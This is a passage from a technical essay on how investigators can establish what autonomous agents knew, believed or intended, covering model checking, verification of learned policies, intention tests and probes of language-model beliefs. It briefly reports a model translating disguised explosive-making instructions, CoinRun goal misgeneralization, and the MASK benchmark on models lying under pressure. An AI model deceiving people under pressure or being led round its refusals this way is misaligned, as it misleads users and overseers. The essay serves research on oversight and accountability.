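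These results matter more to designers than to investigators, because the difficulty lies in asking whether something can ever happen. After an accident, the number of steps is fixed and there is a record of what the agent observed. Given a model with probabilities, an investigator can calculate the agent's probability at the moment of choice by updating it one observation at a time. But a designer who asks in advance whether any sequence of readings could bring the robot above a 5% risk may get no answer.

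### Ways to reduce the work

MCMAS could handle the submarine's 47 billion states because it describes large sets of states instead of listing them. For example, the description "the sensor works" picks out half of all combinations, however many other variables there are. Checkers often store such descriptions as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, by Huang and van der Meyden, gives algorithms of this kind for all four types of memory that MCK offers. In practice, these symbolic methods reach their limit at roughly 100 to 200 variables, according to *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking Using Conditional Independence* (van der Meyden, 2017).

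For BDI programs, building the graph of states once and handing it to a faster checker saves time when investigators have several formulas to check, as they usually do. It saves no time for a single formula, because building the graph takes nearly all the time. Dennis and colleagues tested six formulas, each longer than the last. Checking the first five separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes in total, and AJPF crashed on the sixth. The graph for the sixth records every belief that the other five mention, so on their figures, building it once and checking all six in SPIN should take about 23 minutes.

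Exporting the graph also makes it possible to check properties that can't be expressed in AJPF. Dennis and colleagues exported a program for an unmanned aircraft, whose radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time, to PRISM, a checker that handles probabilities. PRISM calculated a 0.9 probability that the aircraft takes evasive action when a collision is possible. AJPF separately checked that if the aircraft *believes* there will be a collision, it eventually evades. Together, the two results show that in the 10% of cases where the aircraft fails to evade, it never believed there would be a collision. However, the graphs were small. The largest had 408 states and took 19 seconds to build and 1.3 seconds to check.

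Another approach is to check agents one at a time. Five agents with a thousand states each could have 10¹⁵ joint states, but checking them separately involves only 5,000. In the satellite test, the researchers used a real program only for the leader and replaced the other four agents with random messages that could arrive whenever the leader acted. They then added their assumptions about the missing agents to the formula. One version reads roughly: "if the leader always comes to believe that satellite 1 is holding its position after telling it where to go, then the leader never believes that something bad has happened." Someone still has to show that satellite 1 and its messages make the assumption true.

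A bounded search considers only runs up to a chosen number of steps. It can find a short counterexample but can't rule out longer ones. When checking what an agent knew, its reliability depends on what the agent remembers. An agent with a clock never confuses two different times, so a checker can stop at step 10 to find out whether the agent knew at that step that someone was there. An agent with only its current observation might confuse step 10 with step 500, and a search that stops early would miss this and wrongly report that the agent knew. Even short protocols can be slow to check this way. One of van der Meyden's examples, in which participants broadcast messages anonymously over several rounds, took MCK 96 seconds with four participants and more than two hours with five.

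Van der Meyden's own remedy removes variables that make no difference to the formula. Suppose the robot's battery gauge has no connection with its sensor or with pedestrians. The battery reading then gives the robot no information about who is at the crossing, so the checker can leave it out. More generally, a checker can drop some of an agent's observations if they add no information about the fact in question once the remaining observations are known. This property is called conditional independence, and the checker can find cases of it from a diagram of which variables depend on which.

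With 12 dining cryptographers, the method cut the checking time from 2,775 seconds to 0.05, and MCK could handle 100 of them in under ten seconds. In a test of whether an eavesdropper learns the first bit of a 40-bit encrypted message, the method was more than 10,000 times faster because the other 39 bits were irrelevant. It helps much less when a formula mentions nearly everything. In one protocol with 20-bit messages, checking that the receiver learns *no* bit of a certain message took 342 seconds with the method and 184 without it. Van der Meyden proves that the simplified model always gives the same verdict as the original, a guarantee that many other simplifications lack.

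### When a simpler model changes what the agent knew

Abstraction means replacing a system with a simpler one that has fewer states to check. The simpler version often loses detail about what can't happen, so it allows situations that never occur. It may also leave out situations that do occur, usually because the modeller didn't think of them. The stuck sensor and the plastic bag showed that either error can change what the crossing robot knows. The direction of the change follows a general rule.

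Suppose a larger model contains every reachable state of a smaller one, plus some extra states, and the agent's observation in each shared state is the same in both models. Let *f* be a plain fact, meaning one whose truth in a state depends only on that state, such as "someone is at the crossing".

1. Suppose that the agent knows *f* in state *s* of the larger model.
2. By the definition of K, *f* is true in every state of the larger model that the agent can't tell from *s*.
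3. These include every state of the smaller model that the agent can't tell from *s*.
4. So *f* is true in all of those too, and the agent also knows *f* in state *s* of the smaller model.

Adding states can therefore remove an agent's knowledge of a plain fact but never create it, and leaving states out has the opposite effect. The same proof works for an agent that remembers its full history if a "state" includes everything that has happened so far. If the fact is a danger, including impossible states may lead investigators to wrongly excuse the agent, and omitting real ones may lead them to wrongly blame it. These errors are reversed if the agent is required to know that the crossing is *clear*, because extra states can then make an innocent robot look as if it entered without being sure.

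An investigator can apply the rule to two models, a generous one that includes everything that might conceivably happen and a lean one that includes only situations engineers have shown to be possible. If the agent knew of the danger even in the generous model, it had that knowledge available. If it didn't know even in the lean model, it didn't have that knowledge. If the two models give different verdicts, the answer depends on states that are only in the generous model, and engineers can try to find out whether those states can occur.

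The rule fails when a formula contains "does not know". Suppose that a human operator watches the robot's readings on a screen, and that in reality the sensor never mistakes anything for a person. When the reading is "person", both the robot and the operator know that someone is there. Now a modeller wrongly adds a state in which a plastic bag produces the same reading. The robot no longer knows that someone is there, and the operator, who sees the reading, now *knows that the robot doesn't know*. The operator has gained this knowledge only because the model includes an impossible state, and it could lead to a charge that the operator relied on a robot that couldn't tell people from bags.

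A similar problem affects statements about what *may* occur, which are important here because knowing a risk means knowing that an action may cause harm. Suppose that barriers stop anyone from stepping onto the crossing after the robot has taken its reading, but the modeller leaves them out. From every state of this model, there is some run in which the robot enters and hits someone. In the model, the robot therefore "knows" that entering may cause a collision, even when its reading is "clear". In the real system it doesn't know this, because there is no such risk at an empty crossing, so the verdict that it knew the risk is wrong.

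Many useful formulas combine statements about what an agent knows with statements about what it doesn't know. The formula for the submarine's mission control combines "it knows that one of five faults has occurred" with "it doesn't know which". Adding impossible states to the model could make the first part false, and leaving out possible ones could make the second part false. A model with too many or too few states can therefore give the wrong verdict on the whole formula.

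A stored belief, by contrast, depends only on the program's memory in that state, so adding runs elsewhere can't change whether the robot believes `clear`. Extra runs only add places where a formula such as "whenever the robot enters, it believes `clear`" can fail. If it fails in a run that could never happen, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, and an engineer can inspect it and dismiss the false alarm. If the formula passes despite the extra runs, it also holds for the real ones. Leaving out real runs is dangerous because they might contain violations.

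This is why the generous perception models in BDI verification work well there but are unsuitable for computing knowledge. A model that lets any combination of percepts arrive in any situation tests stored beliefs thoroughly. If the same model is used to compute available knowledge, however, no reading ever rules anything out, so the agent never knows anything about its surroundings and looks blameless in every accident. This mistake can go unnoticed. If an investigator uses the checker to test whether "whenever the robot hits someone, it didn't know they were there", the formula passes, and there is no counterexample to examine.

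### When proofs become cheap

Besides model checking, one can verify a program by writing a mathematical proof and having a computer check each step. Such a proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, so it avoids state explosion, but until recently it needed a great deal of skilled work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and the one for the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

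AI systems are starting to do this work. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, describes a 2026 evaluation in which Claude, working as an agent, had high success rates at writing formal specifications of what a program should do and at verifying programs end to end.

Making proofs easier to produce could help most with what agent model checkers assume without checking. For example, AJPF did not check the calculation behind the cruise control's belief `safe`. Anyone who tried to prove that a car at the printed stopping distance can always stop in time would have failed, and would probably have noticed the missing term. AI systems could also prove the assumptions about satellite 1 that the check of the leader left unproved. Even undecidable problems would become a little easier, since undecidability rules out a single algorithm for all cases but not a proof in a particular case.

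A proof establishes only the formula that someone chose to prove. "The robot believed that the crossing was clear" has a less settled meaning than "the program never makes a memory error." For the robot that hit someone, a prover could establish three correct statements that point towards different verdicts: the robot stored the belief `clear`, it didn't know the crossing was clear, and it knew the crossing was clear if its sensor worked.

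Choosing the right formula is hard even for ordinary software. In the evaluation that ScienceToStartup describes, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the programming problems, but the benchmark's own scoring accepted those specifications for only 81.3% of the problems. Those problems had reference answers to compare against. Nobody has a reference answer for "believed", so an investigator has to choose a formula and defend it before any proof can count as evidence about the robot.

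## Learned policies: what can be proved or inferred without a belief store

The methods described so far require someone to have written down what the agent's states mean. A programmer chose the name `clear` for the BDI robot's belief, and a modeller listed the local states from which MCMAS calculates what an agent knows. A learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions produced by training, has no such labels.

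Suppose the delivery company replaces the crossing robot's program with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries out actions in a simulator, gaining points for deliveries and losing them for collisions, and the training procedure gradually adjusts it towards whatever scores well. The finished network is recurrent, which means that at each step it combines a new reading with a list of numbers left over from the previous step, then produces an action and a new list. This list, called the hidden state, is the network's only memory, and none of its numbers has a label such as "person" or "danger".

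If this robot hits someone, an investigator can still compute its available knowledge, meaning what it could work out from its readings, because that depends only on the sensor and the crossing, regardless of what processes the readings. But the robot has no list of beliefs to read, and no plans whose guards would show whether a warning could affect its choice.

### Turning a network into constraints

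In many networks, a typical unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit is therefore always in one of two modes, and in each its output is a linear function of its inputs. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses this to check recurrent networks against temporal formulas. It writes out the network at every step as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit's mode, and does the same for the network's surroundings. A standard optimisation solver then searches for a run that breaks the formula.

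Their own example is small enough to follow by hand. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which may take any values between 0 and 1 at each step. It computes

*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*z* = ReLU(*y*₁ − *y*₂ + previous *z*)

where *z* starts at 0 and is the network's only memory. Is *z* at most 2 after three steps? A quick method called bound propagation tracks only the smallest and largest value that each number could have. It finds that *y*₁ is at most 1 and *y*₂ is at least 0, so *z* could grow by 1 at every step and reach 3. It therefore can't answer the question. The exact method keeps track of the fact that *y*₁ and *y*₂ come from the same inputs, which means that *y*₁ can never be larger than *y*₂. So *z* never grows, and stays at 0 forever.

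This proof also shows that the network, unlike most useful networks, retains no information about earlier inputs, because its memory always holds 0. If one of those inputs was a warning, the network no longer held it one step later.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide formulas about a fixed number of steps. They tested their method on a policy for landing a spacecraft in a simple simulated game, using a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units, and asked whether the craft's tilt would be within a given limit after a given number of steps. For ten steps, this took between 396 and 553 seconds, depending on the tilt limit. An earlier method took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds, and an older one exceeded its 10,000-second time limit at just six steps. Large language models have billions of weights, so this approach is still very far from being able to verify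 one.

Formulas with "always" or "eventually", which set no limit on the number of steps, are undecidable in general, but a checker can still settle many individual cases. To prove that a property always holds, it can look for a set of states that contains every starting state, that the system never leaves, and whose states all have the property. Hosseini and colleagues used this method to prove that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. Each check took 12 seconds or less. A network with the same 32 units in a single layer was much harder to verify, and two of its four checks ran out of time.

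All these formulas describe the surroundings, such as the tilt of the spacecraft or the angle of the pole. Hosseini and colleagues say they are not interested in reasoning about agents' hidden states, although including them would be trivial. A formula such as "whenever the robot enters, its seventh hidden number is below 0.3" would indeed be easy to write, but it is hard to find out whether the seventh number has anything to do with people. That requires probes or other ways of reading a network's activations.

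The encoding could still help test another condition for knowing a risk, that the information could affect the choice. A solver could check whether two copies of the network can ever act differently when they receive the same inputs, except that only one receives the warning. If they act identically on every input sequence as long as the one before the accident, the warning could not have affected the choice, so it did not give the robot knowledge of the risk. If they can act differently, the solver returns a pair of input histories in which the warning changes the action. This is weaker evidence than a negative result, because the warning might matter in that pair of histories and not in the accident. Hosseini and colleagues did not run this check, but their constraints seem able to express it.

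### Which memories lead to a crash

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that the correctness of learned policies increasingly depends on their history. The same observation can lead to different actions, depending on what the hidden state retains from earlier steps. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) therefore fix a single observation and ask how many of the agent's possible hidden states would make it take an unsafe action.

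Calculating this exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Marzari and Marchesini estimate it instead:

1. During training, they record which hidden states the network has in which situations.
2. They train a classifier on these records to judge whether a given hidden state could really arise in a given situation.
3. They draw hidden states at random and keep the ones that the classifier accepts.
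4. They run the network from each of these and count the unsafe actions.

Standard statistics then give the number of samples needed. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, getting an estimate within five percentage points of the true value with 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and another 10,400 to count unsafe actions.

They tried this on agents that had learned to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The table gives the share of hidden states that led to a collision:

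| Grid | Hidden units | Exhaustive calculation | Sampling with the classifier | Sampling without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44%, in 223 seconds | 1.42%, in 0.03 seconds | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, in 1,051 seconds | 13.37%, in 0.02 seconds | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79%, in 0.02 seconds | 4.94% |

The last column is so high because most randomly chosen hidden states are memories that no real history could produce. Impossible states also made the crossing robot look ignorant or guilty, and here they would make a fairly safe agent look dangerous.

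The estimate for the largest grid has a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero or more than 3%. The percentages also count each hidden state equally, whether the agent enters it every day or once a year, so they don't measure how often the agent would crash. And the classifier learns what is possible from histories that occurred in training, but an accident may well follow a history that wasn't among them.

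This method can show an investigator that the robot's memory affected whether it entered after a given reading, but not what the robot remembered. Another paper, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), also works backwards from a given set of states to those that could lead to it, which suits an investigator starting from a collision.

### Extracting a finite machine

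It may be easier to replace the network with a finite-state controller small enough to read. The controller has a few memory nodes, a rule for choosing an action from the current node and observation, and a rule for moving to the next node. A controller for the crossing robot might need only two nodes, one for "has seen a person" and one for "hasn't", although a human would have to supply those names. Because the controller is finite, a model checker can examine it together with a model of the surroundings.

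Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a recurrent network, record many of its runs, and build a controller that matches its actions on those runs as closely as possible. One of their two methods arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches after which the network behaves similarly. The other trains a second network whose memory is restricted to a fixed number of nodes, then extracts its rules.

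With the second method, only three memory nodes were enough for the controllers to come close to the original network's performance on all seven test problems. On the largest, a drone problem with about 520,000 states, the network reached its target with an estimated probability of 0.61 and the controllers with a probability of 0.58.

The controllers did worse when one policy had to work across many variants of a problem. In one such test, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the second network a continuous memory instead of a few nodes, it matched the original, so the loss came from reducing the memory to nodes.

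Suppose the model checker finds that the controller never enters after reading "person". Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that such guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. The easiest way to make the guarantee apply to the robot is to have it run the controller instead of the network, which is roughly what Hudák and colleagues have in mind. But this doesn't help an investigator whose robot was running the network when it hit someone.

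If the network chose the agent's actions, a verdict containing "never" applies to it only if the network and the controller choose the same action after every history that can occur. Agreement on recorded runs doesn't establish this. The tree-merging method converges to an exact copy as the number of runs grows without limit, but only if the network is equivalent to some finite machine. The other method has no such guarantee.

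Verdicts about probability transfer more easily from one policy to the other. If neither policy makes random choices and they act differently in at most 0.1% of runs, their probabilities of a collision differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, because they do the same thing in all the other runs. Testing 3,000 independent runs without finding a difference would give about 95% confidence in that limit. Similar scores would not establish it, because two policies can crash equally often in different circumstances. An accident is also likely to be an unusual run, where testing has had the least chance to reveal a difference between the policies.

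An extracted controller may reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly and still omit some of what the network knew. In epistemic model checking, the controller's memory nodes can serve as the agent's local states, so the agent is taken to know only what those nodes distinguish. But tree-merging treats two histories as the same if the network goes on to behave the same way after both. Suppose one robot receives a warning and loses it, while another still has the warning in its hidden state and enters regardless. If neither ever acts on the warning, extraction gives both a controller in which the histories with and without the warning lead to the same node. Model checking the controller would therefore show that neither robot knows about the danger, even though the warning the second robot overrode would have been the clearest sign of a knowing choice.

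Using the hidden state itself as the local state has the opposite fault. Two histories will often produce slightly different hidden states, perhaps differing only in the tenth decimal place, and under K any difference is enough to tell the histories apart. The network would then "know" almost everything it had ever observed, including things that have no effect on what it does.

### The intention quotient

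One can also examine what an agent's choices suggest about its aims, without looking inside its network. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. The paper compares the probability of an event, such as a collision, under the agent's policy with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. A model checker calculates all three.

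The *scope of agency* is the highest minus the lowest, and measures how much the agent's choices mattered. The *intention quotient* is the agent's position between the two:

(actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose the probability that a car hits a pedestrian would be 90% if it tried to hit them, 10% if it tried to avoid them, and 70% under its actual policy. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

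In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They decided in advance that a quotient of at least 0.75 would be evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 evidence against it, provided the scope was at least 0.5. *Towards Responsible AI* calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. They also excluded cars that stop when nobody is near, to avoid comparing the agent with an absurdly cautious one.

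In the original accident the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18. The car could hardly have changed the outcome by then, so its behaviour gave little evidence of its aims. The researchers then generated variations in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian more or less cautious, and the truck sometimes absent. With 21 scenarios the scope rose to about 0.5 and the quotient to about 0.85, which counts as evidence of intent. Of two other cars in the same situation, one ended with a quotient of 0.14, which counts as evidence against intent. The other still had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which is inconclusive.

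The first verdict was correct. *Towards Responsible AI* reveals that its author programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if the chance arose. This is encouraging, although a policy written by hand to hit people is easier to diagnose than a network that learned unsafe behavior in training. The method also needs a policy that specifies a choice for each state in the model. Someone would first have to translate a neural network into that form, which brings back all the difficulties of extraction.

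A deeper problem is that a robot can get the highest possible score for intent without believing that anyone was there. In the crossing robot's original accident, waiting would have made a collision impossible and entering made it certain, so the scope of agency and the intention quotient are both 1.

Varying the scenario helps, because the robot waits when its sensor works, which gives a quotient of 0. But the average quotient then depends on the mix of scenarios, even though the robot is the same. With one stuck-sensor scenario and one working-sensor scenario, the average is 0.5, which is inconclusive. With three stuck and one working, it is 0.75, which is evidence of intent. With one stuck and three working, it is 0.25, which is evidence against intent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the agent's beliefs, which is part of why they claim only incomplete evidence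 of intent.

### Ignorance and indifference

Someone who takes a dangerous action may have underestimated the danger or may not have cared about it. Choices alone can't always tell these apart. Suppose an agent acts whenever

*p* × *c* < 1

where *p* is its own estimate of the probability of harm, *c* is the cost it attaches to the harm, and 1 is what it gains by acting. One agent puts the risk at 0.05 and the cost at 10. Another puts the risk at 0.5 and the cost at 1. The product is 0.5 for both, so both act. If the true risk is 0.5, the first has made a mistake and is at worst negligent, while the second saw the danger clearly and looks reckless.

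Offering the agents different gains doesn't help, because both will stop acting when the gain falls below 0.5, which reveals the product but not the two numbers in it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general result that, without further assumptions, even complete knowledge of how often an agent chooses each action in each situation doesn't determine its rewards, its beliefs and the weight it gives to the future.

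Changing the evidence works better. Suppose both agents receive a new sign of danger that is ten times as likely if harm is coming as if it isn't, and both update their estimates by the ordinary rules of probability:

| Agent | Estimated risk | Cost of harm | Product | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the risk, before the sign | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cares little, before the sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
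| Underestimates the risk, after the sign | 0.34 | 10 | 3.4 | No |
| Cares little, after the sign | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | Yes |

Now they behave differently, because the first agent's estimate had plenty of room to rise, while the second's was already high. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a method in economics that relies on agents updating in this way. Its main drawback, according to the paper, is that it probably needs a large number of observations. This is less of an obstacle with a learned policy, because an investigator can run the policy in a simulator thousands of times.

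The main weakness is the assumption about updating. A network may react to the new sign far too strongly, or not at all, and the investigator would then mistake a quirk of its training for a belief. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), when an agent doesn't choose optimally, watching it in many more tasks need not reveal what it wants. The investigator has to assume something about how beliefs lead to actions, but the assumption can be fairly weak. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether language models' stated probabilities are consistent with their actions, and it assumes only that an agent pursues its goals roughly coherently.

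Another solution is to find out independently how large a penalty the agent assigns to harm. If we knew the penalty was 10, we could work out the agent's estimate of the risk from the lowest gain for which it would act. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming, reasonably, that they want to win. For a learned policy this looks even easier, since its designers chose the reward and can look it up.

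But a policy doesn't necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Someone who assumed that the agent wanted the coin would have concluded that it believed the coin was at the end of the level, but it had probably never learned to pursue coins.

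### Intended and foreseen

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun to test a definition of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's reward. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, if Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends their growth. The definition is close to Ashton's counterfactual test.

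In the behavioural version, an investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

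Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals. The agent must choose the best policy under every possible change to its surroundings, and it must change its policy only when it gains by doing so. These conditions are demanding for an accident investigation because they exclude an agent that hit someone after misjudging a risk, since that agent did not choose the best policy by its own standards.

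One of their own examples shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French text, which was in fact instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test concludes that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped when that outcome was guaranteed. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence, which was meant to fix the outcome, also gave it new information that drew its attention to what the text was.

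Even a perfect test of intention would not show whether the agent knew the risk. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if something else was going to destroy it. They accept this result because they set out to define direct intent. But the law would also take Bob's knowledge into account.

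For the same reason, the test can't distinguish the robot with the stuck sensor from the late robot that detects a person and drives on. Neither robot intends the collision. If a simulator guarantees that the person will be hit whatever the robot does, both robots still enter, one because it detects nobody and the other because it is running late.

Removing the late robot's reason to hurry, however, does distinguish it from the robot with the stuck sensor. Suppose the late robot assigns a penalty of 0.5 to hitting someone and gains 1 by crossing at once. It enters whether or not anyone is there. If it has plenty of time and gains only 0.2, it enters an empty crossing but waits for a person, so it must be able to tell whether someone is there. The robot with the stuck sensor acts the same whether or not someone is there, however much time it has.

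This test can miss an agent that knows about the danger but gives it no weight, because such an agent will not wait, however little it gains by going ahead. A positive result shows only that the agent can detect the danger under the test conditions. A robot that waits for people when it has time may still have failed to detect the person it hit when it was late.

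## What counts as a belief of a language model, and how well it can be read

An investigator can question a language model, and many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This provides more evidence than in the case of the crossing robot, whose neural network can't be questioned about the person it hit. It also makes it very easy to say that a model "believed" something. To check such a claim, the investigator first needs to know what would make it true.

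A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Many layers then transform these lists and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations.

### Whether there are beliefs to find

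Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a model achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps. Likewise, a model will predict the word after "New Orleans is in" more reliably if it has information about where New Orleans is.

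This reply defeats the argument without showing that models have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none. An investigator can also concede the sceptics' arguments that a model means nothing by its words, or that those words don't refer to things in the world. Even if both were true of a network, it could still carry a signal of danger that changes what it does, which is enough for knowledge of the risk.

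Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis treated belief as part of the best overall interpretation of what someone says and does. On this view, a model believes that a server is real if that belief, combined with some plausible goal, makes the best sense of its behaviour in many situations, regardless of how the network stores the belief.

The trouble is that behaviour usually fits several combinations of belief and goal, as it did for the agent that underestimated a risk and the agent that didn't care about it. With people, economists can narrow the options by paying for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone privately puts the probability of harm at *p* and announces the figure *x*. They receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the harm occurs and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. Their expected payment is

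*p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

which is highest when *x* = *p*, so the honest figure pays best. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

Another reason Herrmann and Levinstein gave for not relying on behaviour was that models did no long-term planning and could do little except produce text. This reason is much weaker now that language-model agents work through long tasks with tools. Their case for looking inside the model has held up better, because researchers can read every number a model computes, change any of them and rerun the model, which they can't do with a human brain. On this approach, a model believes *p* if it internally marks *p* as true and uses that mark, along with other information, to compute its output.

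### Four standards

Researchers usually look for such a mark by training a probe, a small classifier that receives some of the model's activations, but not the text, and predicts whether the text is true. A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether it has found something "belief-like". Each standard is a matter of degree.

| Standard | Test | Example of failure |
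|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the probe's readings with settled facts that the model should have learned | The readings are right for "Penguins can fly" but wrong for "Penguins cannot fly" |
| Coherence | Reword, negate and combine sentences | "Paris is in France and Proust was French" gets a different reading when its halves swap places |
| Uniformity | Apply the same probe to a new subject | The probe works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
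| Use | Change the activations that the probe reads, and watch the output | The output stays the same |

Accuracy alone has already misled researchers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where chance is about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

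Adding negations to a set of sentences is easy, but other confounds are harder to remove. Researchers need facts that nobody seriously disputes to score a probe, and nearly all such facts are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe that detected "most Westerners believe this" would therefore score just as well as one that detected "the model believes this".

Accuracy also seems an odd standard for an accident, where the model's belief may be false. If a probe's reading disagrees with the facts, either the model had a false belief or the probe misread it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. An interpretation that works for those matters can then reveal the speaker's mistakes about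 harder ones. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that what works for easy cases also works for hard ones.

Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method around this idea. Herrmann and Levinstein found that it also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that coherence isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because too many other things are coherent. For instance, the beliefs of most Westerners are roughly as consistent as the model's own.

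The evidence on uniformity is discouraging, though Herrmann and Levinstein call it weak. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The direction seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. One explanation they proposed is that models represent truth separately for several types of statement and have no general marker for it.

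Without uniformity, a probe trained on encyclopaedia facts such as geography may be useless to an investigator, who needs to know what the agent believed about its immediate situation (for example, "this server belongs to a real company"). The investigator could train a new probe on situations like the accident, but the training examples would need labels. Researchers can label whether each server was real, but not whether the model believed it was, since that is what they are trying to find out.

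### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it, but a model can give an answer that it would contradict in other circumstances. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures how often this happens. For each example, the researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to lie. Then they ask it about the same proposition three times without pressure and, if the proposition is yes-or-no, twice more indirectly. A second language model identifies the position in each answer, and a program compares the positions. An evasive answer such as "some people say" counts as taking no position.

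The comparison separates honesty from accuracy. A model that consistently answers that penguins can fly, and repeats it under pressure, is honest but wrong.

The benchmark contains over 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some push the model to deny a well-known fact, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave honest answers 53.6% of the time on the benchmark as a whole. Because the prompts are designed to elicit dishonest answers, this result is weak evidence about everyday conversation. But a model explaining an accident to people who may retrain it is arguably under some pressure too.

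What MASK calls a belief is just another statement by the model. Repeating the question detects a model that answers at random, but if a model gives the same false answer all five times, the benchmark would record that answer as its sincere belief.

One of the six categories doesn't use the questions. Its prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to mislead the user, and the benchmark assumes that the model believes the fact because it is in the prompt. That is reasonable for a short prompt with one important fact, but it would be much less reasonable for an agent with hundreds of pages of logs in its prompt and a warning somewhere in the middle. The agent has available knowledge of the warning because it has observed it, but it may have drawn no conclusion from it.

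Asking a model can therefore provide some evidence of what it believed, but weaker evidence of when it believed it, because the question usually comes after the action. An investigator can do better by restoring the conversation to the moment before the action and asking there. A standard language model keeps no memory between conversations, so the restored copy should have the same information as the original. But the new question can draw the model's attention to something it had passed over, as the extra sentence about C-4 probably did for GPT-4. In that case, the answer shows what the model would have concluded if asked, much like the X operator of algorithmic knowledge, which is true even if the program never ran its procedure.

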